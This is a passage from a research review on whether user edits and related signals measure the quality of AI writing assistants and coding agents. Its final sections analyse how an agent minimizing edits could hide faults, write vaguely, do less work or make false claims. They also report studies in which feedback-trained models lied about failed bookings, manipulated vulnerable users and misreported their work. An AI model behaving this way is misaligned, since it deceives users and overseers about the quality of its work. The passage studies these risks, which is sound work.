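Retention was a better indicator of usefulness here than in GitHub's study. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds, and found that those from CodeLlama-7b, the least helpful model, were kept least often. They note that programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it, which raises acceptance but not retention. However, the study compared only three models, so the least helpful one would come last by chance a third of the time.

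Programmers can believe AI makes them faster when it slows them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by the research organization METR, in which 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed.

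These developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues list this unreliability among the likely causes of the slowdown. Extensive editing may be a better sign of lost time than of how productive people feel, which would also fit the retention results from *The RealHumanEval*. But reviewing and cleaning up AI output took only 9% of the developers' time, so it can't fully explain the slowdown.

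The 19% figure is out of date because it describes the tools of early 2025. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect. METR considers the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of developers withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Developers also found it hard to report their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran.

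In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. With measurements this uncertain, it isn't clear how much developers still overestimate the benefit.

GitHub later moved away from acceptance rate, and in LeadDev's *The rise* (2025), Laura Tacho of the analytics company DX strongly advised against using it as a key measure of productivity.

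### What is an edit when an agent writes the code?

Autocomplete suggests a short piece of text for the programmer to accept or change. A coding agent can take a request, change many files and run the tests itself. Suppose a user asks an agent to add a "forgot password" page. The agent changes nine files and reports that the page works. The user tries it and writes back, "The email never arrives." The agent then changes another 40 lines.

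The edit distance between the agent's first version and the final one is 40 lines, but the user typed four words and edited no code. Counting the 40 lines therefore overstates the user's typing. Counting only the user's own edits gives zero, even though the first version didn't work. Neither count includes the time spent testing the page.

Researchers can still look for direct edits in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review before merging. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers accepted 83.8% of agent-written pull requests, compared with 91.0% of human-written ones. About 45% of the accepted agent pull requests were revised first, most often to fix bugs. But human-written pull requests were revised too, and the number of revisions didn't differ significantly between the two groups. An edit rate for agents therefore means little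 without a human rate to compare it with.

How often developers edit accepted code also depends on their role in the project. According to *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), core developers modified 28.3% of the agent pull requests they accepted, while peripheral developers modified 23.5%. Core developers mostly reorganized the code and improved its documentation, and peripheral developers frequently fixed bugs as well. If core developers edit more because they know the project's standards better, their extra edits don't mean that the agent served them worse.

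Acceptance is as ambiguous for a whole pull request as for a line of code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which is based on a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests, concludes that the outcome alone isn't enough to judge the agent. Some rejections had to do with a project's workflow rather than the code, and some successful pull requests included commits added by the reviewers.

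### Code that is still there weeks later

Another option is to check at fixed intervals how much of the agent's code remains. Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, calls this the "Keep Rate". Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that the company uses it to compare versions of the software around the model, reasoning that code people have to fix was worse to begin with. The Keep Rate also accounts for code that the agent replaced at the user's request, which a count of the user's own edits would miss.

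The largest risk is that code changes for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed about 649,000 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. Only 36% of the commits that modified agent-written code were bug fixes, while 38% were improvements, documentation or new features, and the proportions were similar for human-written code. A file's size and recent history were also better predictors of whether someone would modify it than the code in it was, so retention partly measures how busy that part of the project is.

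By the end of 2025, developers had modified 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human-written ones, counting every pull request equally. Within the same project, an agent's line was about 17% less likely to be modified at any given time than a human's. This is strong evidence against the claim that agents write disposable code, but Rahman and colleagues point out that code can remain unmodified because nobody has found its defects yet.

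The result also depends on how long the code is tracked. Agents and humans did not differ overall in the first two weeks, and the gap appeared only later. In those two weeks, developers modified 8.3% of the lines written by supervised assistants such as Copilot and Codex, 12.0% of those written by Devin, a more autonomous agent, and 9.6% of those written by humans.

These figures include every kind of change, so a revert, which undoes an earlier change, counts the same as a renamed variable. A revert would be a clearer sign of trouble, but even that could mean the project's plans changed.

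Studies of code survival have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because of their methods. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), the same team analyzed its data in 88 ways. Code from supervised assistants almost always lasted at least as long as human code. Devin's code was modified sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when the researchers counted every line as independent evidence. Once they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, that number fell to three, which is no more than chance would produce.

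The team also cites a study by Xia and Miller in which agent and human code lasted about equally long, but agent code received more bug fixes. When Rahman and colleagues applied that design to their own data, the bug-fix result depended on how they classified the changes. A company that compares two agents by Keep Rate could run into similar problems, especially if the agents work on different projects.

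### Dissatisfied replies

When users correct an agent by writing to it, we may learn more from their messages than from the code. Cursor uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied, and has also trained on such replies. Heule and Katz consider it a strong sign of success if the user moves on to the next feature, and a reliable sign of failure if they paste in an error report.

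Other researchers interpret the same behavior more cautiously. The labeling rules in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) count "okay" followed by a new task as neutral. A pasted error is negative by default if it came from following the assistant's instructions, but neutral if it clearly has another cause. A change of mind is neutral unless the user also sounds dissatisfied. Someone has to make these judgments before a message can count for or against an agent, and "let's try a different approach" could easily be read as either a change of mind or dissatisfaction.

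Replies do carry some information about failures. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined sessions in which an agent had misreported its work. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of the messages studied, against 18% in a comparison sample. Excluding the messages in which users first challenged the agent lowers the 40% to 31%. Some messages were specific, such as one reporting that a fix was "still failing" in the project's automated tests. But about half the messages in the sessions with false reports were neutral, so the absence of a complaint is weak evidence that the work was sound.

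In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) tested how well such signals predict users' ratings. They collected more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users of the coding agent OpenHands, who rated about 5% of the sessions. The researchers trained models to predict the ratings from 15 features of each session, including the tone of the user's messages, the number of messages, and whether the agent uploaded the finished code to the project. The best model's predictions correlated with the ratings at only .29. Language models that read the whole session did worse, at .14 to .23.

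Even with many signals combined, these models explained less than a tenth of the variation in satisfaction between sessions. Their predictions were more useful for comparing agents. Adding the predictions to the real ratings narrowed the ranges of uncertainty around the estimated differences between agents by nearly 40%.

User satisfaction also leaves out problems that users don't notice. In the sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. The rate was about the same whether they wrote some of the code themselves or left all of it to the agent. But code written entirely by the agent introduced security vulnerabilities at 3.2 times the rate of code that users and agents wrote together.

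## When do edits, or their absence, misreport what a person wants?

An edit log can mislead about what a user wants. An unedited draft may be right, but it may also have a fault that the user missed or didn't think worth fixing. Users may also edit a draft for reasons other than a fault in it.

### A simple model of when people edit

Suppose a person edits a draft only if they notice a fault and fixing it is worth the effort. If a manager's draft email asks for a report by Friday, which is too late for the board meeting, the manager has to notice the mistake. They will then almost certainly fix it, because changing the day takes two seconds and the meeting may depend on it. If the whole email is too stiff, the manager may notice but send it anyway, because fixing it means rewriting every sentence and a stiff email rarely does much harm.

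Let f be the share of drafts that have a fault, n the chance that the user notices it, and w the chance that a fault they notice is worth fixing. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that no draft has more than one fault and that users never touch a draft without one. Users then edit a share fnw of all drafts, and among the drafts they leave alone,

share with a fault = f(1 − nw) / (1 − fnw)

If 20% of drafts have a fault and the user fixes 90% of the faults, about 2% of the unedited drafts are faulty. If the user fixes a third of the faults, 14% of the unedited drafts are faulty.

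A developer can't tell from a low edit rate whether the drafts are good or the reader is careless. If 20% of drafts have a fault and a user fixes a third of them, the user edits 6.7% of drafts. A user who fixes 90% of faulty drafts would edit the same share if only 7.4% had a fault.

Edit distance also doesn't show why a user left a fault in place, since it is zero whether they noticed the fault or not. A user who noticed it may prefer leaving it to fixing it, while one who missed it would have wanted it fixed.

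The effort of fixing faults also distorts comparisons between drafts, because people have the most reason to tolerate the faults that would take the most editing. If the manager corrects a misspelled name in one email but puts up with the wrong tone throughout another, the email with the wrong tone gets the better score because the manager edited it less.

### Errors that doctors sent to patients

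Researchers plant faults in drafts to measure how often people notice them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes such an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. One had a typo in the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines. The third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

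In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors in the AI-generated drafts, and only one corrected all four. The average physician missed two-thirds of the errors, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use.

These figures also show that an edited draft can still contain its worst fault. At least 13 physicians missed each error, but at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited the draft without correcting the error. A system trained on their final texts would learn their wording changes and also reproduce the medical error.

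How much we can infer from an unedited draft also depends on how often physicians leave sound drafts unedited. If they left 40% of faulty drafts and 80% of sound ones unedited, then with four faulty drafts out of 18, about 13% of the unedited drafts would be faulty, compared with 22% of all drafts. The lack of an edit would then be modest evidence of quality. But if physicians like to put things in their own words and leave only 40% of sound drafts unedited, the lack of an edit would be no evidence of quality.

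The physicians may have been less careful than usual because the patients were fictitious, or more careful because they knew researchers would look at their replies. Biro and colleagues suggest another reason for the misses. Most of the drafts were fine, so the physicians may have become less vigilant as they went along.

If vigilance falls as drafts improve, edits could fall without any reduction in the errors people send. Suppose an assistant makes an error in 20% of its drafts and users catch 60% of them. The next version makes an error in only 10% of drafts, but users have come to trust it and catch only 20% of the errors. The edit rate drops from 12% to 2%, but 8% of the emails users send still contain an error. The experiment didn't vary the error rate, so we don't know whether vigilance falls this much in practice.

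### Which faults reviewers catch

Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in a children's emergency department, where a language model drafted discharge summaries for 58 patients. Doctors edited 48 of the drafts, so they were clearly reviewing most of them to some extent. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

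The doctors may not have noticed the wrong expansions, since a plausible medical term is easy to skim past. They may also have noticed some and not bothered to correct them, because the researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the final records that physicians would use. In the model's terms, nw was about 27% for these errors, but we don't know whether n or w was low.

These doctors' edits would be a skewed measure of errors for training a system. Unsupported additions and wrong expansions were equally common, but the doctors corrected three times as many unsupported additions, so avoiding those would reduce edits much more. If the system learned to imitate the final documents instead, its training data would contain four unsupported additions and 16 wrong expansions.

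Missing information may be even harder to catch because the reader has to recognize what isn't there, as O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) suggest in *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical documentation. This is plausible, but Biro and colleagues' experiment doesn't support it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of the time. However, the experiment included only four errors, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

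Some omissions aren't faults from the user's point of view. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts that found six omissions. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the draft. A physician who would have left it out anyway loses nothing by accepting the draft. The audit also found one invented treatment, a splint and dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

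The share of drafts with a fault also depends on the standard. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes by three commercial AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a medical visit and draft the note. It found a verified failure in 28% of the notes by the most lenient standard and 97% by the strictest. By the strictest standard, nearly every unedited note is under-edited, but few doctors would want to fix every failure it includes.

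In a study cited by O'Kane and colleagues, human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But older speech recognition often produced nonsensical sentences, which may be easier to spot than a fluent sentence that names the wrong drug. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, argue that a fluent AI note encourages clinicians to accept it quickly and with little effort. They also point out that studies of AI scribes in real use have measured time and workload, not whether clinicians catch errors.

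We therefore don't have a good estimate of how many errors survive review in everyday practice, but some evidently do. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that AI scribes had recorded the wrong drug names and diagnoses in National Health Service records (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*).

### Do people miss the AI's style, or not mind it?

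It is harder to tell whether someone has overlooked a fault in style. In a study by Baumler and colleagues, 81 participants picked types of text in which their personal style mattered to them. Each person wrote two texts unaided, then edited AI drafts of four others until the drafts sounded right. The researchers measured style with a model that converts each text into a list of numbers and was trained to give similar lists to texts by the same author.

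Editing moved the drafts toward the participant's unaided style (g = 0.55, where g is the size of a difference in standard deviations) and away from the AI's (g = −0.41). But the edited texts were still much closer to the AI's style than to the participant's own (g = −1.43). Participants nonetheless rated them as true to their personal style as the texts they had written unaided, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations.

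The participants may have missed the remaining traces of AI style. Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may look for well-known signs, such as em dashes or the word "delve", and overlook subtler patterns. If so, the participants stopped editing too early by their own standards.

Alternatively, the style model may measure features that people don't care about. The edits provide some evidence for this. Some included apparent typos and nonstandard punctuation, which made the texts measurably more like the participants' unaided writing. Someone who is happy to send an apology letter without their usual typos hasn't overlooked anything, even if the letter is statistically less like their own writing.

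Still, the style model provides some evidence, because its scores correlated with participants' own ratings, though only at .24. The gap may also look larger than it is, because the unaided texts were on different tasks. A person's wedding vows may not sound much like their letters of apology, even when they write both alone.

The effort of editing could also explain some of the result. Participants may have noticed a phrase wasn't quite theirs and decided it was close enough, especially since nobody would receive the letter. The study is good evidence that people stop editing well before a draft matches their measured style, but much weaker evidence that they didn't get what they wanted. A direct test would show people where the draft still differs from their style and ask whether they want to change it. Baumler and colleagues propose tools that do something similar, but worry that such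 tools could end up defining for people what it means to sound like themselves.

### What happens when silence counts as approval

Missed faults do more damage when a system learns from them. CIPHER, for example, treats a nearly unedited draft as confirmation of the preference used to write it. A simplified version of such a system might start with a single stored description of the manager's taste, "formal", which is wrong. For each new email, it picks an earlier email at random and reuses the description stored with it. If the manager fixes the tone, the system stores the right description with the new email; otherwise, it stores another copy of the wrong one.

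If the manager fixes a stiff email with probability q, then after t emails the expected share of stored descriptions that are wrong is roughly t to the power −q. The table gives the exact expected shares.

| Chance that the manager fixes the tone | Wrong after 100 emails | Wrong after 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 33% | 24% | 11% |
| 10% | 66% | 52% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

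If users catch 33% of errors, about the same rate as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study, the system still learns, but very slowly. Ten times as many emails only halve the share of wrong descriptions. CIPHER retrieves the most similar past emails rather than random ones, so these exact figures won't apply to it.

The bottom row is the most worrying because no amount of data corrects a fault that the manager never fixes.

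### Edits to drafts with nothing wrong

People often edit sound drafts, though the model assumed they never do. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a pilot at UC Davis Health in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe. The physicians checked 356 drafts for omissions, inaccurate inclusions, invented content and bias. They found none of these problems in 68% of the drafts, and in 5.3% they found errors that could cause serious harm. But among 960 drafts for which the scribe's vendor supplied editing data, physicians left only 14.9% unedited. If both samples are typical, physicians edited more than half of all drafts even though they found none of these problems in them.

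The amount of editing in each specialty was a misleading guide to the quality of its drafts. Ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 drafts they checked a perfect score, yet they typically changed 34.4% of the words. Family doctors typically changed 8.3%, although some of their drafts scored less than half marks. The 34.4% figure comes from only 21 notes, so one or two doctors who rewrite heavily could account for it.

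These physicians were rating safety, so their edits may have fixed problems unrelated to safety. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified 713 edits to 200 notes from 33 specialties. They found that 40.0% of the edits involved tests and procedures, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medications. Changes to terminology (11.6%) and style (7.2%) were less common.

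Some edits clearly correct mistakes, as when one clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 milligrams. But an edit can concern a medication without correcting an error, as when a clinician replaces the brand name "Lexapro" with its generic name, "escitalopram". Guo and colleagues didn't check whether the drafts were wrong and say they can't determine why a clinician made any given edit, so their study doesn't show that most edits correct mistakes.

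Edits that express more doubt are especially hard to interpret. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians' edits added hedges more often than they removed them, often changing "due to" to "likely due to". The AI drafts may have stated causes too confidently, but the clinicians may also have been protecting themselves or following their department's custom.

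Some edits add information that the system never had. Most AI scribes don't have access to the patient's chart, so they can't check the spelling of a name. In one note, a clinician changed a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease, to a suspected drug reaction after a negative test. If the result came back after the visit, the draft may have accurately recorded what the clinician said.

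Edits can also add local knowledge that the AI lacked. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye specialists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, in some cases by editing AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted generic answers to the clinic's practices and its patients' expectations. Even a better writer would have needed to know the clinic to avoid those edits.

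People also change their minds. Suppose the manager asks for an email with a Thursday deadline and gets one, but after reading it decides Wednesday would be safer and changes the day. The draft followed the instructions exactly, but the log shows the same edit as if the assistant had got the day wrong.

For a system that learns from edits, those caused by a changed mind or a late test result are mostly noise, which tends to average out over many drafts. Edits for house style reflect a lasting preference that the system should learn. But it would be a mistake to treat them as evidence that the drafts were bad, for instance when comparing an assistant used in a department with strict conventions to one used elsewhere.

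### The same draft, different editors

How much people edit depends heavily on who they are. In the UC Davis pilot, individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, but they were editing notes about different patients. For a closer comparison, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, gave two groups the same instructions for editing French translations of English research abstracts about language technology. One group was 16 researchers in that field, who were encouraged to edit their own abstracts. The other was four people, a mix of translators, linguists and translation students. The table gives each group's average HTER for each translation system.

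| System | Researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 13.8% | 7.1% |
| Systran | 19.7% | 8.5% |
| eTranslation | 24.4% | 10.6% |

Overall, the researchers' HTER, a measure of how much they edited, was more than ten percentage points higher than the translators'. Within each group, the amount of editing ranks the systems in the same order as a detailed count of errors, but this doesn't hold across groups. The researchers edited the output of DeepL, the best system, more than the translators edited the output of eTranslation, the worst. A company that gave one system to each group and compared the edits could easily pick the wrong system.

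The researchers edited more heavily than the translators and produced better texts. Minder and colleagues scored 24 machine translations that both groups had edited, deducting points for each error according to its severity. The average score was 62 out of 100 before editing, 78 after the translators' edits and 87 after the researchers'. The counts below, from the same texts, help explain the difference.

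| What happened to the text | Researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a faulty passage | 285 | 227 |
| Left a faulty passage alone | 68 | 131 |
| Changed a correct passage | 132 | 75 |

The researchers made 115 more changes than the translators, 58 of them in faulty passages and 57 in passages that were already correct. Even the translators, who edited lightly, made a quarter of their changes in passages that had no faults.

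Minder and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the groups. Translators learn to make only necessary changes, and they may also have lacked the technical knowledge to recognize some errors. Many of the abstracts the researchers edited were their own, and an author may want a particular phrase even when the translation is correct. With only four translators, individual habits could matter a lot. All of the most severe errors left after editing were in a single text edited by one translator.

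Skilled writers may also edit more because they expect more. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 professional writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 AI-written paragraphs, between seven and eight per paragraph. Other experts largely preferred the edited versions, so the edits reflected more than one writer's taste. A less experienced writer might have left the same paragraphs alone. If a developer rewards low edit distance across all users, the assistant will get its best scores from the users least able to see what is wrong.

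### When people want to edit

The model also treats editing purely as a burden, but people sometimes value influencing the result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) let people choose whether to rely on an algorithm's imperfect forecasts. People were considerably more likely to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. They were also more satisfied with the process. Some of their adjustments may therefore have expressed a wish for some control rather than disagreement with the forecast.

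Writing is more personal than forecasting, so people may want more control over it. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite work by Zhou and Sterman suggesting that imperfect AI suggestions can get writers more involved in rewriting, which may preserve their sense that the text is theirs. They also cite evidence that people who used ChatGPT to generate ideas felt less responsible for those ideas. If the manager is writing a eulogy rather than asking for a report, they may prefer a draft that leaves room for their own memories to one that needs no edits.

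When Baumler and colleagues asked participants how they would like to write such personal texts in the future, 58 chose to edit an AI draft, 20 chose to write alone, and only three chose to use an AI draft unedited. The 58 may value editing itself, or they may expect the drafts to need work, since they found the edited texts more usable than the original drafts. To find out which, researchers would have to offer people drafts that already match their style and see whether people still edit them.

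The 20 who preferred to write alone cared less than the others about efficiency and more about the drafts' lack of originality. Reducing the editing wouldn't help them much, because effort wasn't their main objection.

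## How could an agent reduce edits without serving the user?

Users overlook some faults and tolerate others, so their edits are an imperfect record of what they want, even when nobody trains on them. If a developer penalizes an agent for every edit, the agent can lower the penalty without correcting its faults, as long as users overlook or tolerate them.

### Two ways to lower the expected cost

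Misra and colleagues use an expected edit cost that depends on the draft and on q(y′ | x, y), the probability that a user in context x turns draft y into y′. They treat q as a fixed fact about the user and assume that more edits mean a worse draft. But a user's edits also depend on their state of mind s, including how carefully they read, how much they trust the assistant and what they want. The probability is then q(y′ | x, y, s).

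An agent can therefore lower the expected cost by writing a draft that needs fewer changes. It can also lower it by getting the user to make fewer of the changes a draft needs, either through how it writes the draft or by changing s. The edit count doesn't distinguish between these. A fuller measure of what the user loses would be

total cost = edits made + harm from the faults left in the final text

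Suppose an assistant could write either of two notices to customers. Draft A is correct, but the manager would restyle 12 words. Draft B reads well but gives the wrong closing date for an offer. The manager notices the error 40% of the time and fixes it with one word, so the expected edits are 12 for A and 0.4 for B. If an uncorrected error is as bad as 50 word edits, A is equivalent to 12 edits and B to 0.4 + 0.6 × 50 = 30.4, so an assistant that minimizes edits would choose the worse draft.

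The table shows what happens to Draft B as the error gets harder to spot. Draft A always scores 12 on both measures.

| Chance that the manager notices the error | Expected edits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| 78% | 0.78 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 30.4 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 45.1 |

Draft B is the better choice only if the manager notices the error at least 78% of the time, and physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught only about a third of the errors. Yet B has fewer expected edits in every row, and that number falls as the error gets harder to spot. Which draft is better also depends on how much harm the error does. If the manager notices it 40% of the time, A is better only if leaving the error uncorrected is worse than making about 19 word edits.

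### Lowering edits through the draft

A fault adds to the expected edit count by the chance that someone fixes it times the size of the fix. Training an assistant to minimize edits therefore mainly removes faults that are obvious and take many edits to fix, and does almost nothing about a plausible wrong figure. If users can't check everything and the developer has no other measure of errors, the faults that remain over time will tend to be hidden ones. This training also discourages the assistant from admitting ignorance. If it writes "contract value not found", the user has to look up the figure and type it in, but if it guesses "$2 million", the user may send the guess unchanged.

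Vague text can also lead to fewer edits than an honest attempt when people correct wrong details much more readily than they supply missing ones. Suppose the assistant has to guess a deadline and is right half the time, and the manager corrects 90% of the wrong guesses with one edit each. Guessing averages 0.45 edits per email, and 95% of the emails go out with the right date. If the assistant writes "soon" instead, replacing it with "by Thursday" takes two edits, but the manager does this only 20% of the time. That averages 0.4 edits per email, and 80% of the emails go out with no date.

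Users accept generic text even from models that weren't trained on edits. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance made writers seem more alike to readers on 22 of 29 attributes, and the writers rarely edited the AI's paragraphs.

An agent could also reduce edits by doing less of the work. If the manager asks for answers to five customer questions and the draft answers only two, the manager may cover the rest in a separate email that the log doesn't link to the draft. An agent that asks a question instead of drafting also gets no edits. Asking is often right, for instance when a five-second answer prevents a wrong deadline. But when answering takes longer than correcting a reasonable guess would have, the question lowers the edit count without helping the user, and the log doesn't record the time spent answering.

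Finally, the agent could reduce edits by writing drafts that are hard to change, if enough users give up on fixing them, as they might with code they can't follow. A fault that takes two edits to fix, and that 90% of users fix, adds 1.8 edits to the expected count. If the same fault runs through the whole text and takes 20 edits to fix, but only 5% of users fix it, it adds just 1.

The agent can take any of these four routes without intending to, because training favors whatever kinds of draft people edited least, even if the agent has no internal representation of the user.

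### Changing the user's mind

An assistant that can talk to the user can also affect how they read the draft. Suppose it adds a note, "I checked every date against your calendar." The note saves the user some work if it is true, but if it is false, the user is less likely to catch and correct a wrong date. A false note can reduce edits in this way when the user trusts the assistant and can't easily verify what it claims.

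People defer to a biased AI fairly often. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer on 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of the trials where it agreed. Some deference is sensible if you think the AI is accurate, but this AI's answers were biased.

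The assistant might also change what the user wants. A manager who reads hundreds of stiff email drafts may come to think emails should be stiff and stop editing them. This can happen only if the preference is malleable and the user sees the drafts often enough, or before making up their mind.

The best evidence that writing assistants can change people's views comes from experiments on political and social opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others got suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly prompted to argue for one side. Judges who rated each sentence found that people who got suggestions were about twice as likely to argue for the model's side as those who wrote alone.

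The participants' opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The assistant that criticized social media shifted opinions the other way. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Haste explains only part of the effect on the posts. The effect was largest for people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still about half as large for those who took four to six minutes. Most participants also did not notice the slant. Even when the model's suggestions opposed their view, only 30% recognized the imbalance.

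A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and others, including some of the same researchers, addressed several of that study's weaknesses. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, opinions on standardized testing moved nearly half a point on a five-point scale toward the AI's position. The suggestions had a stronger effect than a list of the same arguments, so new information can't be the whole explanation. The second experiment measured opinions weeks beforehand and found that they shifted from that baseline on topics such as the death penalty, but not in the control group.

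Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions. This influence can't be seen in an edit log, because the user typed every word. Warning people about the bias didn't reduce the effect, and roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade.

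In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how AI suggestions influence writing by interviewing 19 people as they watched replays of their own writing sessions. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out what they thought, so they judged and built on the AI's ideas instead of coming up with their own. In logs of 1,291 sessions, seeing a suggestion on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the final essay, even after allowing for text copied directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

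However, AI bias doesn't always carry over into people's writing. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and cites a study by Baumler and Daumé in which people's stories still tended toward stereotypes when the AI suggested words that went against those stereotypes.

In most of these experiments, researchers built in the bias, and none trained a model to reduce edits. The experiments show that drafts and suggestions can change what people want to say, but not that training on edits would cause such changes. These changes could still happen unintentionally, because an assistant with a slant will tend to pull users toward that slant.

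### What a model learned from user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can find such strategies. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down from users played by other language models. The four settings included booking trips and talking through personal problems as if with a therapist. The model's behavior was almost entirely acceptable at first, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training.

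The booking setting is the closest to drafting. The tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give negative feedback if the assistant mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. Penalizing edits could easily reward the same false claim, since a user who believes the flight is booked has no reason to correct the message.

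In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior, such as drug use, in users who rewarded it for doing so. When only 2% of users rewarded this behavior, the model learned to recognize them from context and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language then showed no difference from the original model. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if each user has a separately trained model. Their concern applies to learning from edits because much of that research aims to adapt an assistant to one person.

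Two attempts to prevent the behavior had limited success. Adding safety examples didn't help much in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the agent from lying, but the agent learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

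The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often wrote that it was willing to manipulate or deceive the user for the user's own good. It rarely gave an openly harmful motive. This is weak evidence about what the model intended, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

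The main limitation is that the researchers chose settings where they expected bad behavior and programmed simulated users to reward it. These users also gave thumbs-up rather than edits, and flattery may earn a thumbs-up more easily than it prevents an edit. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others from the same period, in which real people gave the feedback and models learned to convince them that wrong answers were right. Later evidence from real users is less direct. Röttger and colleagues think the distortions they found most likely come from training models on human ratings, but they didn't compare models trained with and without such ratings.

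### When the user's preferences can change

If an assistant can change what a user wants, it is no longer clear what serving that user means. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a modified Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts in a series of steps. Normally, one fixed function R assigns a reward to each step. In their version, the reward also depends on θ, the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can change θ. One natural goal is then to maximize

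R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + … + R_θₜ(step t)

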